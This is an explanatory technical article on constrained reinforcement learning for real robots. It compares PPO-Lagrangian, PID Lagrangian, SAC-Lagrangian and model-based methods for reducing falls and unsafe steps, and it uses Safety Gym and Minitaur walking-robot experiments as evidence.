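# Off-policy and model-based Lagrangian methods for reducing safety violations on real robots

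## Violation rates, total violations and constrained reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Engineers use it to teach robots to walk, grasp and steer, mostly in simulators, where a fall does no harm. A robot that learns on its own hardware can do damage each time it falls or hits something. The total damage depends on how often this happens throughout training, including the early attempts. Constrained reinforcement learning is a standard way to limit this damage. The learner maximises its task score while keeping unsafe behaviour below a threshold set by a person.

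The most widely used constrained methods need millions of environment steps to train, so even a low violation rate adds up to many violations. Several other methods reuse old experience or train inside a learned model of the environment, and need far fewer steps. They should therefore cause fewer violations in total, provided their violation rate is not much higher.

### Rewards, costs and budgets

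At each time step, a robot in state $s$ takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a new state $s'$. The *policy*, written π, is the rule that picks the action. In current work it is usually a neural network that outputs a probability distribution over actions. The *reward* is a number that measures progress on the task, such as distance covered towards a goal. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends at a time limit or a failure, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode.

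At each step, a constrained learner receives a *cost* $c$ in addition to the reward. The cost is positive when the robot does something unsafe, and is often 1 on an unsafe step and 0 on every other step. A *violation* is either an unsafe step or an unsafe event, depending on the study. For example, a robot that leans against a pillar for 40 steps has had one collision but 40 unsafe steps.

Most methods also train *critics*, which are learned functions that predict future reward (a reward critic) or future cost (a *cost critic*) from a state, or from an action in a state. The learner can use these predictions to judge an action without waiting for the episode to end.

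*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) gives two reasons for using a separate cost signal instead of subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each collision. First, nobody can work out beforehand which penalty will produce a given level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. Second, even a fixed penalty that eventually produces a safe policy doesn't limit violations during training. OpenAI, where the three worked, compared the penalty to a fine for collisions in an explanation quoted by VentureBeat (2019). Ordinary reinforcement learning sets the fine once, so a driver who earns enough from each trip may keep crashing. Constrained reinforcement learning sets an acceptable collision rate and adjusts the fine until the driver meets it.

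The formal version of this idea is the *constrained Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is a task in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained form adds a cost and a limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of the policy and $J_C(\pi)$ is its expected total cost per episode. The *cost budget* $d$ is the largest $J_C(\pi)$ that the constraint allows. A task with several kinds of danger can have several costs, each with its own budget.

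The constraint applies to the average cost over episodes, so a policy that has nine clean episodes and then one with 250 unsafe steps meets a budget of 25. Many papers also discount later costs by a factor γ slightly below 1 for each step of delay. A policy that is unsafe on 2.5% of its steps has a cost of 25 over a 1,000-step episode without discounting, but only about 2.5 with γ = 0.99, so a budget of 25 is much looser with discounting.

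### The Lagrange multiplier

Gradient methods, which improve a neural network by many small adjustments, have no direct way to handle a hard limit. The usual solution is to charge the policy for going over budget. The *Lagrangian* does this with an adjustable weight λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, which cannot be negative:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

Suppose we choose the policy to maximize $L$ while an opponent chooses λ to minimize it. If the policy is within budget, the bracket is zero or negative, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, and $L$ equals the return. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive and the opponent can drive $L$ towards minus infinity by raising λ. The best choice is therefore the policy with the highest return among those within budget. This max-min argument appears in many places, including *Constrained Policy Optimization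 via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022).

Playing the opponent's best move at every step would work badly, though. For a fixed policy, $L$ is a straight line in λ, so the minimum lies at one end of the allowed range: zero when the policy is under budget, the largest permitted value when it is over. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe this all-or-nothing response as "bang-bang". The plain multiplier method avoids such jumps by moving λ a short way after each batch of experience:

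$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_k + K_I\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\bigr)$$

$K_I$ is a step size. Meanwhile, the policy takes gradient steps that increase $L$ at the current λ. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty weight on violations, which rises while the policy is over budget and can fall once it is safely under.

For example, with a budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode, a step size of 0.02 and a multiplier λ that starts at zero, a first batch averaging 75 unsafe steps per episode raises λ by 0.02 × (75 − 25) = 1.0. The table continues the example with invented averages for five more batches. Its last column adds a correction, the proportional term, which is discussed below.

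| Batch | Average cost per episode | Plain λ | λ with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 65 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 45 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 25 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 20 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

In batch 4 the cost is exactly on budget, but the plain multiplier is at its peak because it is a running total of past excess and nothing has reduced it yet. The policy is still heavily penalised for cost, so it becomes more cautious than it needs to be and loses reward. λ gradually falls only after that, and once it is low enough the cost rises again.

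*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) identifies the plain multiplier update as an *integral controller*, which responds to the accumulated error rather than the present one. Control engineers know that when such a controller is poorly tuned, the controlled quantity and the control signal oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel found this pattern between cost and multiplier in their training runs.

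A one-variable case shows where the swing comes from. Let $x$ be the amount by which the policy exceeds its budget. Left alone, reward-seeking pulls $x$ towards some positive value $x^*$ with strength $a$, while λ pushes it down:

$$\dot{x} = -a(x - x^*) - \lambda, \qquad \dot{\lambda} = \alpha x$$

The dots denote rates of change over training. Differentiating the left-hand equation and substituting the right-hand one gives

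$$\ddot{x} + a\dot{x} + \alpha x = 0$$

which is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction $a$. The weight swings back and forth whenever $a^2 < 4\alpha$. Stooke and colleagues derive the many-variable version, starting from an analysis that John Platt and Alan Barr published in 1988.

Slowing the multiplier doesn't remove the difficulty. Proofs that the plain method converges have relied on λ changing more slowly than the policy, and Stooke and colleagues point out that training may then produce many policies that exceed the budget before the penalty takes full effect. On a real robot those policies cause actual falls or collisions, whereas in a simulator they are only a nuisance on the way to a good final result.

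### Two ways to steady it

The *augmented Lagrangian* adds a quadratic penalty. One way to derive it is to let the opponent choose λ freely but charge it for moving far from the previous value, by adding $(\lambda - \lambda_k)^2 / 2\mu$ to the Lagrangian. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives $\lambda = \lambda_k + \mu(J_C - d)$, or zero if that is negative. Putting this back into $L$ leaves an objective for the policy alone, $J_R(\pi) - \Psi$, where

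$$\Psi = \begin{cases} \lambda_k (J_C - d) + \dfrac{\mu}{2}(J_C - d)^2 & \text{if } \lambda_k + \mu(J_C - d) \ge 0 \\[4pt] -\dfrac{\lambda_k^2}{2\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The LAMBDA algorithm of As and colleagues uses this penalty and either increases μ or holds it constant as training proceeds. The plain method weights each extra unit of cost by $\lambda_k$, whereas this penalty weights it by $\lambda_k + \mu(J_C - d)$, which responds immediately to the current excess. With $\lambda_k = 1$, μ = 0.02 and a budget of 25, the weight is 2.0 at a cost of 75 and 1.2 at a cost of 35. With $\lambda_k = 0.2$ and a cost of 10, the second case applies, so Ψ is constant and the policy is optimized for reward alone.

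The *PID Lagrangian* of Stooke and colleagues leaves the policy's objective as it was and changes the rule for λ. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms of the most common controller in engineering:

$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta_k &= J_C(\pi_k) - d \\
I_k &= \max(0,\; I_{k-1} + \Delta_k) \\
D_k &= \max(0,\; J_C(\pi_k) - J_C(\pi_{k-1})) \\
\lambda_k &= \max(0,\; K_P \Delta_k + K_I I_k + K_D D_k)
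\end{aligned}$$

When $K_P$ and $K_D$ are zero, this is the plain method. The proportional term $K_P \Delta_k$ responds to the present excess. In the last column of the table above, where $K_P$ is also 0.02, the multiplier starts at double the plain value, is already falling when the cost gets back to budget, and is lower than the plain one by batch 5. In the spring equation, the proportional term adds friction, so $a$ becomes $a + \beta$. With $a = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.04$, the plain system oscillates because $a^2 = 0.04$ is less than $4\alpha = 0.16$. With $\beta = 0.3$, it settles without oscillating because $(a + \beta)^2 = 0.25$ is greater than 0.16. The derivative term $K_D D_k$ responds to a rise in cost even when the policy is under budget, as between batches 5 and 6, so it can act before the policy violates the constraint. Because of the max in $D_k$, this term does not respond to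 a falling cost.

Stooke and colleagues show that the two remedies are related despite their different formulas, because the quadratic penalty adds the same kind of damping as the other remedy, along with another term that may or may not help.

They tested their rule in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, where the plain method overshot or oscillated slowly in most environments. Increasing $K_I$ alone also removed the oscillation, but the return fell, apparently because λ swung so violently between extremes that the policy had few chances to learn the task. The proportional term kept costs steady and returns high over a wide range of settings. In one task with a four-legged robot, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

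Later comparisons are less favorable to the PID rule and suggest that a steadier multiplier does not guarantee a safer policy. *Saute RL* (2022) compared the PID rule with a plain multiplier on a close relative of the same learning algorithm and found no significant difference, even after considerable tuning. On a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal, the PID version had a lower average cost during training (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th percentile (83 against 64). Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Safety-Gymnasium* that the PID version spent less of its training in the range they label strongly unsafe. In their results table, however, the plain version stays within its cost limit on 14 of 20 navigation tasks and the PID version on only 9.

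*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates the disturbances that affect the cost and compensates for them. Its method includes the plain and PID updates as special cases, and has so far been tested only in simulation. *CSPO* (2026) notes that PID adds more settings to tune. On a physical robot this is itself a safety problem, because violations also occur during every tuning run.

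### What happens to one transition

How many steps the learner needs is a separate question from how to weigh cost against reward. The number of steps depends mostly on how the learner uses its experience. The basic unit of experience is a *transition*, which consists of a state, action, reward, cost and next state. For example, if a robot swings its arm into a table, the transition has a cost of 1.

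An *on-policy* method learns only from data gathered by the current policy. If a robot hits a table, the collision goes into a batch with the other data from the last few episodes. The learner uses the batch to update the policy, the critics and the multiplier, then deletes it. The network weights retain some of what was learned from the collision, but if later updates weaken it, the robot has to hit the table again to relearn it.

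An *off-policy* method puts the same transition into a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience that often holds data from hundreds of earlier policies. The learner draws from the buffer at random, so it may learn from that one collision many times. This works because the facts in the transition don't go out of date: swinging the arm from that position hits the table whichever policy is in charge. The cost critic $Q_C$ learns by moving its prediction towards

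$$c + \gamma\, Q_C(s', a')$$

where $a'$ is an action that the *current* policy would take in the next state. Old facts thereby feed a prediction about new behaviour. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which SAC-Lagrangian extends with a cost critic and a multiplier, learns in this way. The weak point is that the states in the buffer are those that earlier policies visited, and the current policy may spend its time elsewhere.

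A *model-based* method uses the transition to train a *world model*, which predicts future states, rewards and costs from past observations and planned actions. The learner then generates *imagined rollouts*, trajectories inside the world model during which the robot does not move. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023), for instance, trains one version of its policy on imagined rollouts of 15 steps that begin from replayed observations. If the model is accurate, the policy can learn from thousands of imagined collisions with the table without any physical damage. However, the policy may learn to exploit the mistakes of a bad model, including places where it wrongly predicts safety. The world model normally learns from a replay buffer as well, so model-based methods reuse real data both by replaying it to train the model and by using the model to generate rollouts.

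*Sample efficiency* usually means how few real steps a method needs to reach a given performance. It excludes computing time, which can be far greater for methods that reuse stored data or train on data generated by a model.

### PPO-Lagrangian and the need for fresh data

The standard on-policy baseline is PPO-Lagrangian. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) improves a policy through the *advantage* $A(s,a)$, which measures how much better an action turned out than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The constrained version trains a second critic for cost and replaces the advantage with

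$$A_R(s,a) - \lambda A_C(s,a)$$

so that an action gains probability only if its benefit for the task outweighs its extra cost at the current price. Many versions also divide this by 1 + λ, so that a high multiplier doesn't produce violently large updates.

PPO needs fresh data because its advantage estimates apply to the policy that gathered the data. It corrects for small policy changes by weighting each transition by the ratio of the action's probability under the new policy to that under the old one. To keep this correction reliable, PPO removes the incentive to move the ratio far from 1. After a few passes through a batch, the new policy has moved about as far as the old data can support, and the robot must collect another batch. The multiplier update also needs fresh data because it uses the expected cost of the current policy, which PPO-Lagrangian estimates from the episodes it has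 just run.

Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes of 1,000 steps, for their two simpler robots. A policy that exactly meets a budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode commits 750 per batch. The learner uses those 750 steps for one round of updates and then discards them, and a run of 10 million steps repeats this about 333 times. The researchers wrote that learners without a replay buffer "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them", and they named memory-based and model-based methods as especially interesting for that reason.

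### Safety Gym and its three measures

OpenAI published Safety Gym in November 2019 alongside Ray and colleagues' paper. In the release note, *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI describes it as a way to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while they train. Safety Gym and its successor remain the field's common reference point.

The benchmark has three simulated robots: Point, which moves on a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot has three tasks: reaching a goal, pressing the right button and pushing a box to a target. The obstacles include fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects and "hazards", which are circles on the floor that the robot should not enter. Their layout changes at random at the start of every episode, so a robot cannot memorise a safe route. Eighteen environments have constraints, at two levels of crowding,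 and the researchers recommend six of them (SG6) for groups with limited computing power.

The cost is 1 for each step in which the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise, so violations are counted in unsafe steps. Many of these steps would not damage a physical robot, since it can cross a hazard circle without hitting anything. The counts measure how well a method keeps the robot away from places it should avoid, which is related to, but not the same as, how often a real robot would break.

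Ray and colleagues propose three measures for a training run:

- *Final return*: the average return per episode of the policy at the end of training.
- *Final cost*: that policy's average cost per episode, which should be no more than $d$.
- *Violation rate*: all the cost accumulated during training, divided by the number of training steps. They call it the cost rate; other papers say cost regret.

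The first two measures describe the trained policy, and only the violation rate covers what happened during training. A policy can end up safe after behaving very unsafely while it learned. Ray and colleagues call their choice of a rate over a total "potentially controversial". They defend it as more intuitive and fairer for comparing runs of different lengths, but grant that a much longer run could "average away" a bad start. They also count every unsafe step, including those within the budget, because equal sums of cost usually carry equal risk. A year later, Stooke and colleagues added up only the cost above the budget, so a policy that stays exactly on budget throughout training scores zero, however long the run.

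The original results show why no single measure is enough. Averaged over all eighteen environments, PPO-Lagrangian had about a quarter of the violation rate of unconstrained PPO, but also about a quarter of the return. On the six Doggo environments, it kept a low violation rate but earned essentially no return. A robot that never learns to walk towards its goal may avoid most of the hazards on the way, so comparing violations only makes sense between methods that have learned the task about equally well.

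Safety-Gymnasium, the 2023 successor, rebuilds these tasks on a current version of the physics simulator, adds a racing car and an ant-like robot, and improves the camera-based tasks. It also adds tasks with a speed limit and a library of 16 algorithms. On the speed-limit tasks, Ji and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian reduced cost by 98% and reward by 45% compared with PPO. They list moving to physical robots as future work and warn that their results may transfer poorly to complex real-world applications.

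### From rate to total

For a robot's owner, the quantity of interest is *total violations*, the number from the first training step to the last. When each violation is one unsafe step,

$$\text{total violations} = \text{violation rate} \times \text{number of training steps}$$

Ray and colleagues set a budget of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, which corresponds to a violation rate of 0.025. They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million. LAMBDA, by contrast, trained for 1 million on three of the SG6 tasks and 2 million on the others. A policy that sat exactly on the budget throughout would accumulate the following totals:

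| Training steps | Violation rate | Total unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.025 | 25,000 |
| 10 million | 0.025 | 250,000 |
| 100 million | 0.025 | 2,500,000 |

All three runs satisfy the constraint equally well and score the same on the benchmark's third measure, but the shortest run has one hundredth as many violations as the longest. This difference is the entire argument for using sample efficiency to improve safety, and the argument is strong if the violation rates are equal.

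A method that trains in fewer steps may not commit fewer violations in total. If it needs a tenth of the steps but is unsafe ten times as often, it loses its advantage, because 1 million steps at a violation rate of 0.25 and 10 million at 0.025 both produce 250,000 unsafe steps. Early training, when the policy has learned least, also makes up a larger share of a short run. Suppose two methods both spend their first 200,000 steps at a rate of 0.10 and then settle at 0.025. The faster method trains for 1 million steps and accumulates 20,000 + 20,000 = 40,000 unsafe steps, a rate of 0.040. The slower method trains for 10 million steps and accumulates 20,000 + 245,000 = 265,000, a rate of 0.0265. The faster method has a higher violation rate and averages 40 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode against a budget of 25, but its total is less than a sixth of the slower method's.

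Methods that learn quickly may also have a higher violation rate. Their multiplier has only 1,000 episodes to settle, compared with 10,000 for PPO-Lagrangian. A cost critic that learns from old data can underestimate the danger of new behaviour, and a world model can be inaccurate for places the robot has rarely visited. But a method that learns the task sooner may also learn to avoid hazards sooner, which could lower its rate. The table can't show which effect is larger because it assumes equal rates. The experiments with SAC-Lagrangian, LAMBDA, SafeDreamer and related methods test that assumption.

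## SAC-Lagrangian and the Minitaur walking robot

The Minitaur is a four-legged robot that weighs about 7 kg, with a body 60 cm long and two motors on each leg. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) at Google and Berkeley used soft actor-critic (SAC) to teach one to walk on a flat floor. The robot learned by trial and error in about two hours, without first practicing in a simulator, and the team believed the run was the first of its kind. A person had to pick the robot up whenever it fell or ran out of room. The team named these manual resets and the lack of a safety layer as two of the most serious remaining problems.

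Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, worked on both problems with the same model of robot. They limited how far the torso may tilt and enforced the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, which turns SAC into SAC-Lagrangian. The robot learned to walk on three real surfaces, in two runs without anyone touching it. This success was mostly due to parts of the system other than the multiplier.

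### Soft actor-critic, part by part

SAC trains a policy network and two reward critics on data from a replay buffer. For each state, the policy outputs a bell curve over each motor command, and the robot draws its next commands at random from those curves.

The randomness is part of the objective. *Entropy* measures how spread out the policy's choices are, and equals the average of $-\log \pi(a|s)$. SAC maximises reward plus entropy, with a weight α known as the *temperature*:

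$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\Bigr]$$

The entropy bonus keeps the robot trying alternatives, which can even prevent falls. Haarnoja and colleagues found that in simulation it got the Minitaur to stop diving forward, a behavior that gains distance quickly but often ends the episode with a fall.

The reward critic $Q_\theta(s,a)$ predicts the future reward and entropy bonuses that follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$. For each stored transition, the learner moves both copies of the critic towards the target

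$$y = r + \gamma\Bigl[\min_{i=1,2} Q_{\bar\theta_i}(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a'|s')\Bigr], \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot|s')$$

Here $\bar\theta$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic's weights, which keeps the target from changing abruptly. Taking the minimum over two critics helps prevent overestimation. The policy is trained to choose actions with high predicted values, so it tends to favor actions whose values a critic overestimates, and two critics are less likely to both overestimate the same action.

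The learner then adjusts the policy (the "actor") to lower the loss

$$J_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\Bigl[\alpha \log \pi(a|s) - \min_{i=1,2} Q_{\theta_i}(s,a)\Bigr]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the replay buffer. The state comes from the buffer, but the action comes from the current policy, and the robot need never have tried it there. The critic is a smooth function of the action, so its slope shows which change to the action would raise the predicted value. PPO has no such function and has to try the action on the robot to find out how good it is.

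The temperature α is hard to choose by hand because its best value depends on the size of the rewards, which differs between tasks. Haarnoja and colleagues found that the original form of SAC worked well on the standard simulated benchmarks when they multiplied the reward by 1 to 10, but the simulated Minitaur needed a factor about a hundred times larger. They estimated that searching for a good value took ten times as much data as the training run itself, which would mean many more falls on a physical robot.

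Their solution was to fix a minimum average entropy $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$ and let the algorithm find α. The entropy floor is a constraint, so α becomes its Lagrange multiplier. Gradient descent on

$$J(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\bigl[-\alpha \log \pi(a|s) - \alpha \bar{\mathcal{H}}\bigr]$$

raises α when the policy has become too predictable and lowers it when the policy is more random than it needs to be. Haarnoja and colleagues set the floor at −1 for each dimension of the action, which comes to −8 for the Minitaur's eight commands. (The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative.) The same rule worked on all their tasks. So SAC already contained a Lagrange multiplier before anyone added a safety constraint to it.

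### Adding a limit on tilt

Ha and colleagues measure safety by how far the torso is from tipping over. *Pitch* is the angle by which the robot leans forwards or backwards, and *roll* is the angle by which it leans to one side. Their safety function is

$$f_s(s,a) = \min\bigl(\tfrac{\pi}{12} - |\text{pitch}|,\;\; \tfrac{\pi}{6} - |\text{roll}|\bigr)$$

The limits are 15° of pitch and 30° of roll, and $f_s$ is the smaller of the robot's margins to them. It is positive while the robot is within both limits and negative once the robot exceeds either. At 5° of pitch and 10° of roll, the margins are 10° and 20°, so $f_s$ is 10° (0.17 in radians). At 20° of pitch and the same roll, $f_s$ is −5°. The constraint requires $\mathbb{E}[f_s] \ge 0$.

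Most constrained methods use a cost that is positive when the robot is *unsafe*, so every sign is the other way round. Setting $c = -f_s$ and $d = 0$ converts one form into the other:

| Part of the method | Safety function (positive when safe) | Cost (positive when unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | average $f_s$ at least 0 | average cost at most $d$ |
| Term in the Lagrangian | $+\lambda f_s$ | $-\lambda(c - d)$ |
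| Target for the critic | $f_s + \gamma S(s',a')$ | $c + \gamma Q_C(s',a')$ |
| Term in the actor loss | $-\lambda S(s,a)$ | $+\lambda Q_C(s,a)$ |
| λ rises when | average $f_s$ is below 0 | average cost is above $d$ |

Taking the minimum of two critics' estimates is cautious for a reward critic, and would also be cautious for a safety critic, since a low value of $S$ means danger. This does not carry over to a cost critic, for which the minimum is the more optimistic estimate and the maximum is the cautious choice.

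The tilt function also differs from the usual cost of 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. It signals danger before the robot falls, because the margin is smaller at 14° of pitch than at 3°. But upright steps can offset a fall. For example, nine steps with a margin of +10° and one at −80° average +1°, which satisfies the constraint. This can happen because Ha and colleagues state the constraint separately for each time step of an episode but enforce it with one multiplier per task and an average over stored steps. The method therefore limits average tilt, in the expectation that this will reduce falls.

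The safety critic $S_\psi(s,a)$ predicts the discounted sum of future margins, and learns from the replay buffer in much the same way as the reward critic. The full actor loss is then

$$J_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\bigl[\alpha \log \pi(a|s) - Q_\theta(s,a) - \lambda S_\psi(s,a)\bigr]$$

Ha and colleagues leave the entropy term out of the version they print, but they explain in the appendix that they optimise both multipliers, α for entropy and λ for safety.

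Suppose a long stride has a predicted reward of 12 and a predicted safety of −1, while a short stride has 10 and +1. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores entropy. At λ = 0.5, the long stride scores higher, 11.5 to 10.5. At λ = 2, the short stride scores higher, 12 to 10. The policy switches at λ = 1, and training adjusts λ to find which side of that point the robot needs to meet its safety constraint.

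SAC-Lagrangian updates λ by gradient descent on $\mathbb{E}[\lambda f_s]$, which is the plain multiplier update with the sign reversed. The expectation is over states from the replay buffer. Since tilt is part of the state, λ responds to how much the robot has tilted under earlier policies as well as the current one. PPO-Lagrangian avoids this lag by measuring cost in the episodes it has just run.

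About 50 times a second, the policy draws an action, a filter smooths it to protect the motors, and the robot moves. The learner then stores the transition and takes two gradient steps on its networks before the next action. The two multipliers can have opposing effects. The entropy floor requires some randomness however high λ rises, so even a robot that has learned to be careful will keep making small unplanned movements while it trains.

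### Training on a floor, a mattress and doormats

The 2020 system has two more parts that reduce the need for human intervention. One is a scheduler that helps keep the robot inside the limited training area. The robot learns several tasks at once, such as walking forward and walking backward, and at the start of each episode the scheduler picks the task that should move it towards the middle of the area. If one policy takes the robot to the edge, the policy for the opposite direction brings it back. This works even with poor policies, because the robot usually moves at least a centimetre in the right direction after 10 to 20 attempts. Each task has its own policy, critics, replay buffer and safety multiplier.

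The other part is a hand-designed stand-up controller that puts the robot back on its feet after a fall. Each reset takes more than 12 seconds, longer than an entire attempt at walking, so falls slow training even when they cause no damage.

The table compares the hardware runs with the 2018 run. Ha and colleagues say the 2018 run had hundreds of manual resets, but the 2018 paper gives no count.

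| Surface | Training area | Policies learned | Control steps | Time | Manual resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat floor (2018) | not stated | 1 | 160,000 | 2 hours | hundreds |
| Flat floor (2020) | 5 × 2 m | 2 | about 60,000 per policy | 1.5 hours | 0, 0 and 2 in three runs |
| Foam mattress (2020) | 1.85 × 1.3 m | 2 | 200,000 | 5.5 hours | 20 to 30 |
| Rubber doormats (2020) | 2.4 × 2.4 m | 2 | 150,000 | 4.5 hours | 20 to 30 |

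On the flat floor, the robot learned two gaits in fewer steps than the 2018 system needed for one. In the third run, a person had to intervene twice because the robot was stuck in a corner. A separate session with four tasks (forward, backward, left and right) took 320,000 steps in total, after which the researchers could steer the robot by remote control.

The robot had more difficulty on the soft surfaces. It has to lift its feet higher on the mattress, and its feet catch in the crevices of the doormats. The policy for walking forward on the doormats learned to shake a trapped leg free. Ha and colleagues chose these materials partly because they are difficult to simulate, which is a good reason to train on hardware. They attribute the extra manual resets largely to the smaller training areas.

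### Why the manual resets disappeared

Manual resets fell from hundreds to between zero and two, but the safety constraint may not explain the drop. The 2018 robot needed a person for two reasons, and both could be fixed without a Lagrange multiplier.

Lack of space was one problem. The trained robot walked at 0.32 metres per second, so a successful 10-second attempt took it more than 3 metres, and someone then had to carry it back. The scheduler removes most of that work. In simulations with three sizes of training area, Ha and colleagues found that a robot using the scheduler left the area only 5% to 10% as often as a robot learning a single task.

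The other reason for manual resets was falling, and the stand-up controller lets the robot get up without a person's help. A robot that falls 200 times and gets up by itself each time needs no manual resets, so we can't tell from the reset count whether the constraint prevented any falls. The team also reduced resets by hanging the robot's cables from a swinging rod, so that it stopped tangling itself in them.

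Ha and colleagues attribute the 2020 system's greater sample efficiency to updating the policy at every control step. The 2018 system collected data on one computer and trained on another, so its policy changed only between episodes. A robot that learns within a fraction of a second of a stumble can behave differently in the same episode. This should reduce total falls, but it would help an unconstrained learner just as much.

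The researchers compared falls with and without the constraint only in simulation, and they give no fall counts for the physical robot. Their results therefore don't isolate the constraint's effect on hardware.

### The simulated falls

Ha and colleagues ran the comparison in PyBullet, a physics simulator, with five random seeds per method. They counted falls during training, whereas Safety Gym counts unsafe steps. The robot fell about 40 times before learning a successful policy when trained with SAC and the tilt constraint, and over 100 times when trained with SAC and no safety term. Everything else was the same, so this is the study's clearest evidence that limiting tilt reduces falls.

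Another experiment used SAC with a fixed penalty, which replaces λ with a constant weight $w$ and adds $w f_s$ to the reward. With a weight of 1, the robot fell less often than with the learned multiplier. With a weight of 100, too much emphasis on safety reduced its reward.

The comparison also included PPO and TD3. TD3 is an off-policy method that trains a deterministic policy. Ha and colleagues describe their own method as one of the most data-efficient, and they say the robot fell significantly less with it than with the baselines that had no safety term. They show the falls for PPO and TD3 only as curves and give no totals. They left PPO with a penalty weight of 100 off the reward plot because its reward was so low, near −150. The 2018 study had already found that SAC needed fewer steps and fewer episodes than its competitors on a simulated Minitaur. The number of episodes arguably matters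 more to a robot's owner, since each episode ends in a reset and some end in a fall.

The off-policy learner looks like the better choice for a robot that has to train on hardware. It is less clear whether the Lagrange multiplier adds anything, since a constant did better.

### A learned multiplier against a fixed penalty

If λ settles at some value λ*, the policy from then on has exactly the same objective as it would with a fixed penalty of $w$ = λ*. But a fixed penalty of the right size applies from the first step, whereas the multiplier takes time to reach that value. The robot does a good part of its falling while it is still learning to stand, so a delay at that stage can lead to more falls. This is probably one reason why the tuned penalty had fewer falls. Another is that the researchers chose it after seeing the results. The Lagrangian constraint also only required the average tilt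 to stay within the limits, so once the policy met it, no further reduction in falls was required.

The case for the multiplier is that it avoids a search for the right penalty weight. If the search starts with a weight of zero, the robot falls over 100 times before a second value is tried, so even a perfect second guess cannot keep the total below 40. The tuned penalty is safer only if the right weight is already known, and Ha and colleagues consider searching for it on a physical robot infeasible.

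The advantage grows with the number of tasks. A weight that suits walking forward may be wrong for turning on the spot, where the rewards have a different scale, so each task would need its own search. Ha and colleagues avoid these searches by training a separate λ for each task. They also used the tilt limits to replace two hand-set penalties in the 2018 reward, one for roll (with a weight of 0.5) and one for folding the front legs under the body. A person still has to choose the limits, but it is much easier to say that a robot shouldn't lean more than 30° than to say how many metres of progress a degree of lean is worth.

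A sceptic could reply that an engineer can search for a good fixed weight in simulation and then copy it to the robot. The same simulator that produced the fall counts was also used to find such a weight. In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) found that a simulated four-legged robot fell half as often when they added fixed penalties to a reward for tracking a target speed, and it still reached that speed.

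I expect a penalty weight chosen in a good simulator to be roughly right, but there is some evidence that rankings change between simulation and hardware. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) trained 2,304 walking policies in simulation and tested ten, spread evenly over the range of simulated speeds, on the real robot. All ten walked in the right direction, but the policy with the best simulated score came sixth. If simulation can be wrong about which policy is fastest, it can also be wrong about which penalty is safest, and for surfaces such as memory foam there may be no adequate simulator.

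The Minitaur results suggest that learning the multiplier gives a workable penalty weight in a single run, without a separate search, though with some extra falls compared with the best possible weight. The study gives no reason to think that a learned multiplier is safer than a well-chosen constant.

### SAC on robots in 2025 and 2026

PPO remains the standard algorithm for teaching robots to walk in simulators, where steps can be collected quickly. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) run 8,192 simulated robots in parallel for 24 steps between rounds of updates. That is 196,608 steps per round, more than the Minitaur took in its entire 2018 training run. SAC has usually done worse than PPO in this setting. Sabatini and colleagues traced this to a few implementation details and report that SAC matched PPO on seven simulated legged robots after they corrected them.

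Two of those details matter for robots that can break. SAC spreads its first random actions over the whole range that the software allows, and if that range is far larger than the joints need, the robot thrashes from the first step. Sabatini and colleagues take the range from the robot's joint limits and begin with small movements around its normal stance. They also have the critic keep counting future rewards when an episode ends because time has run out, since treating a timeout like a fall would make it underestimate the value of the states just before the end. Ha and colleagues did the same in 2020 for episodes they stopped at the edge of the training area.

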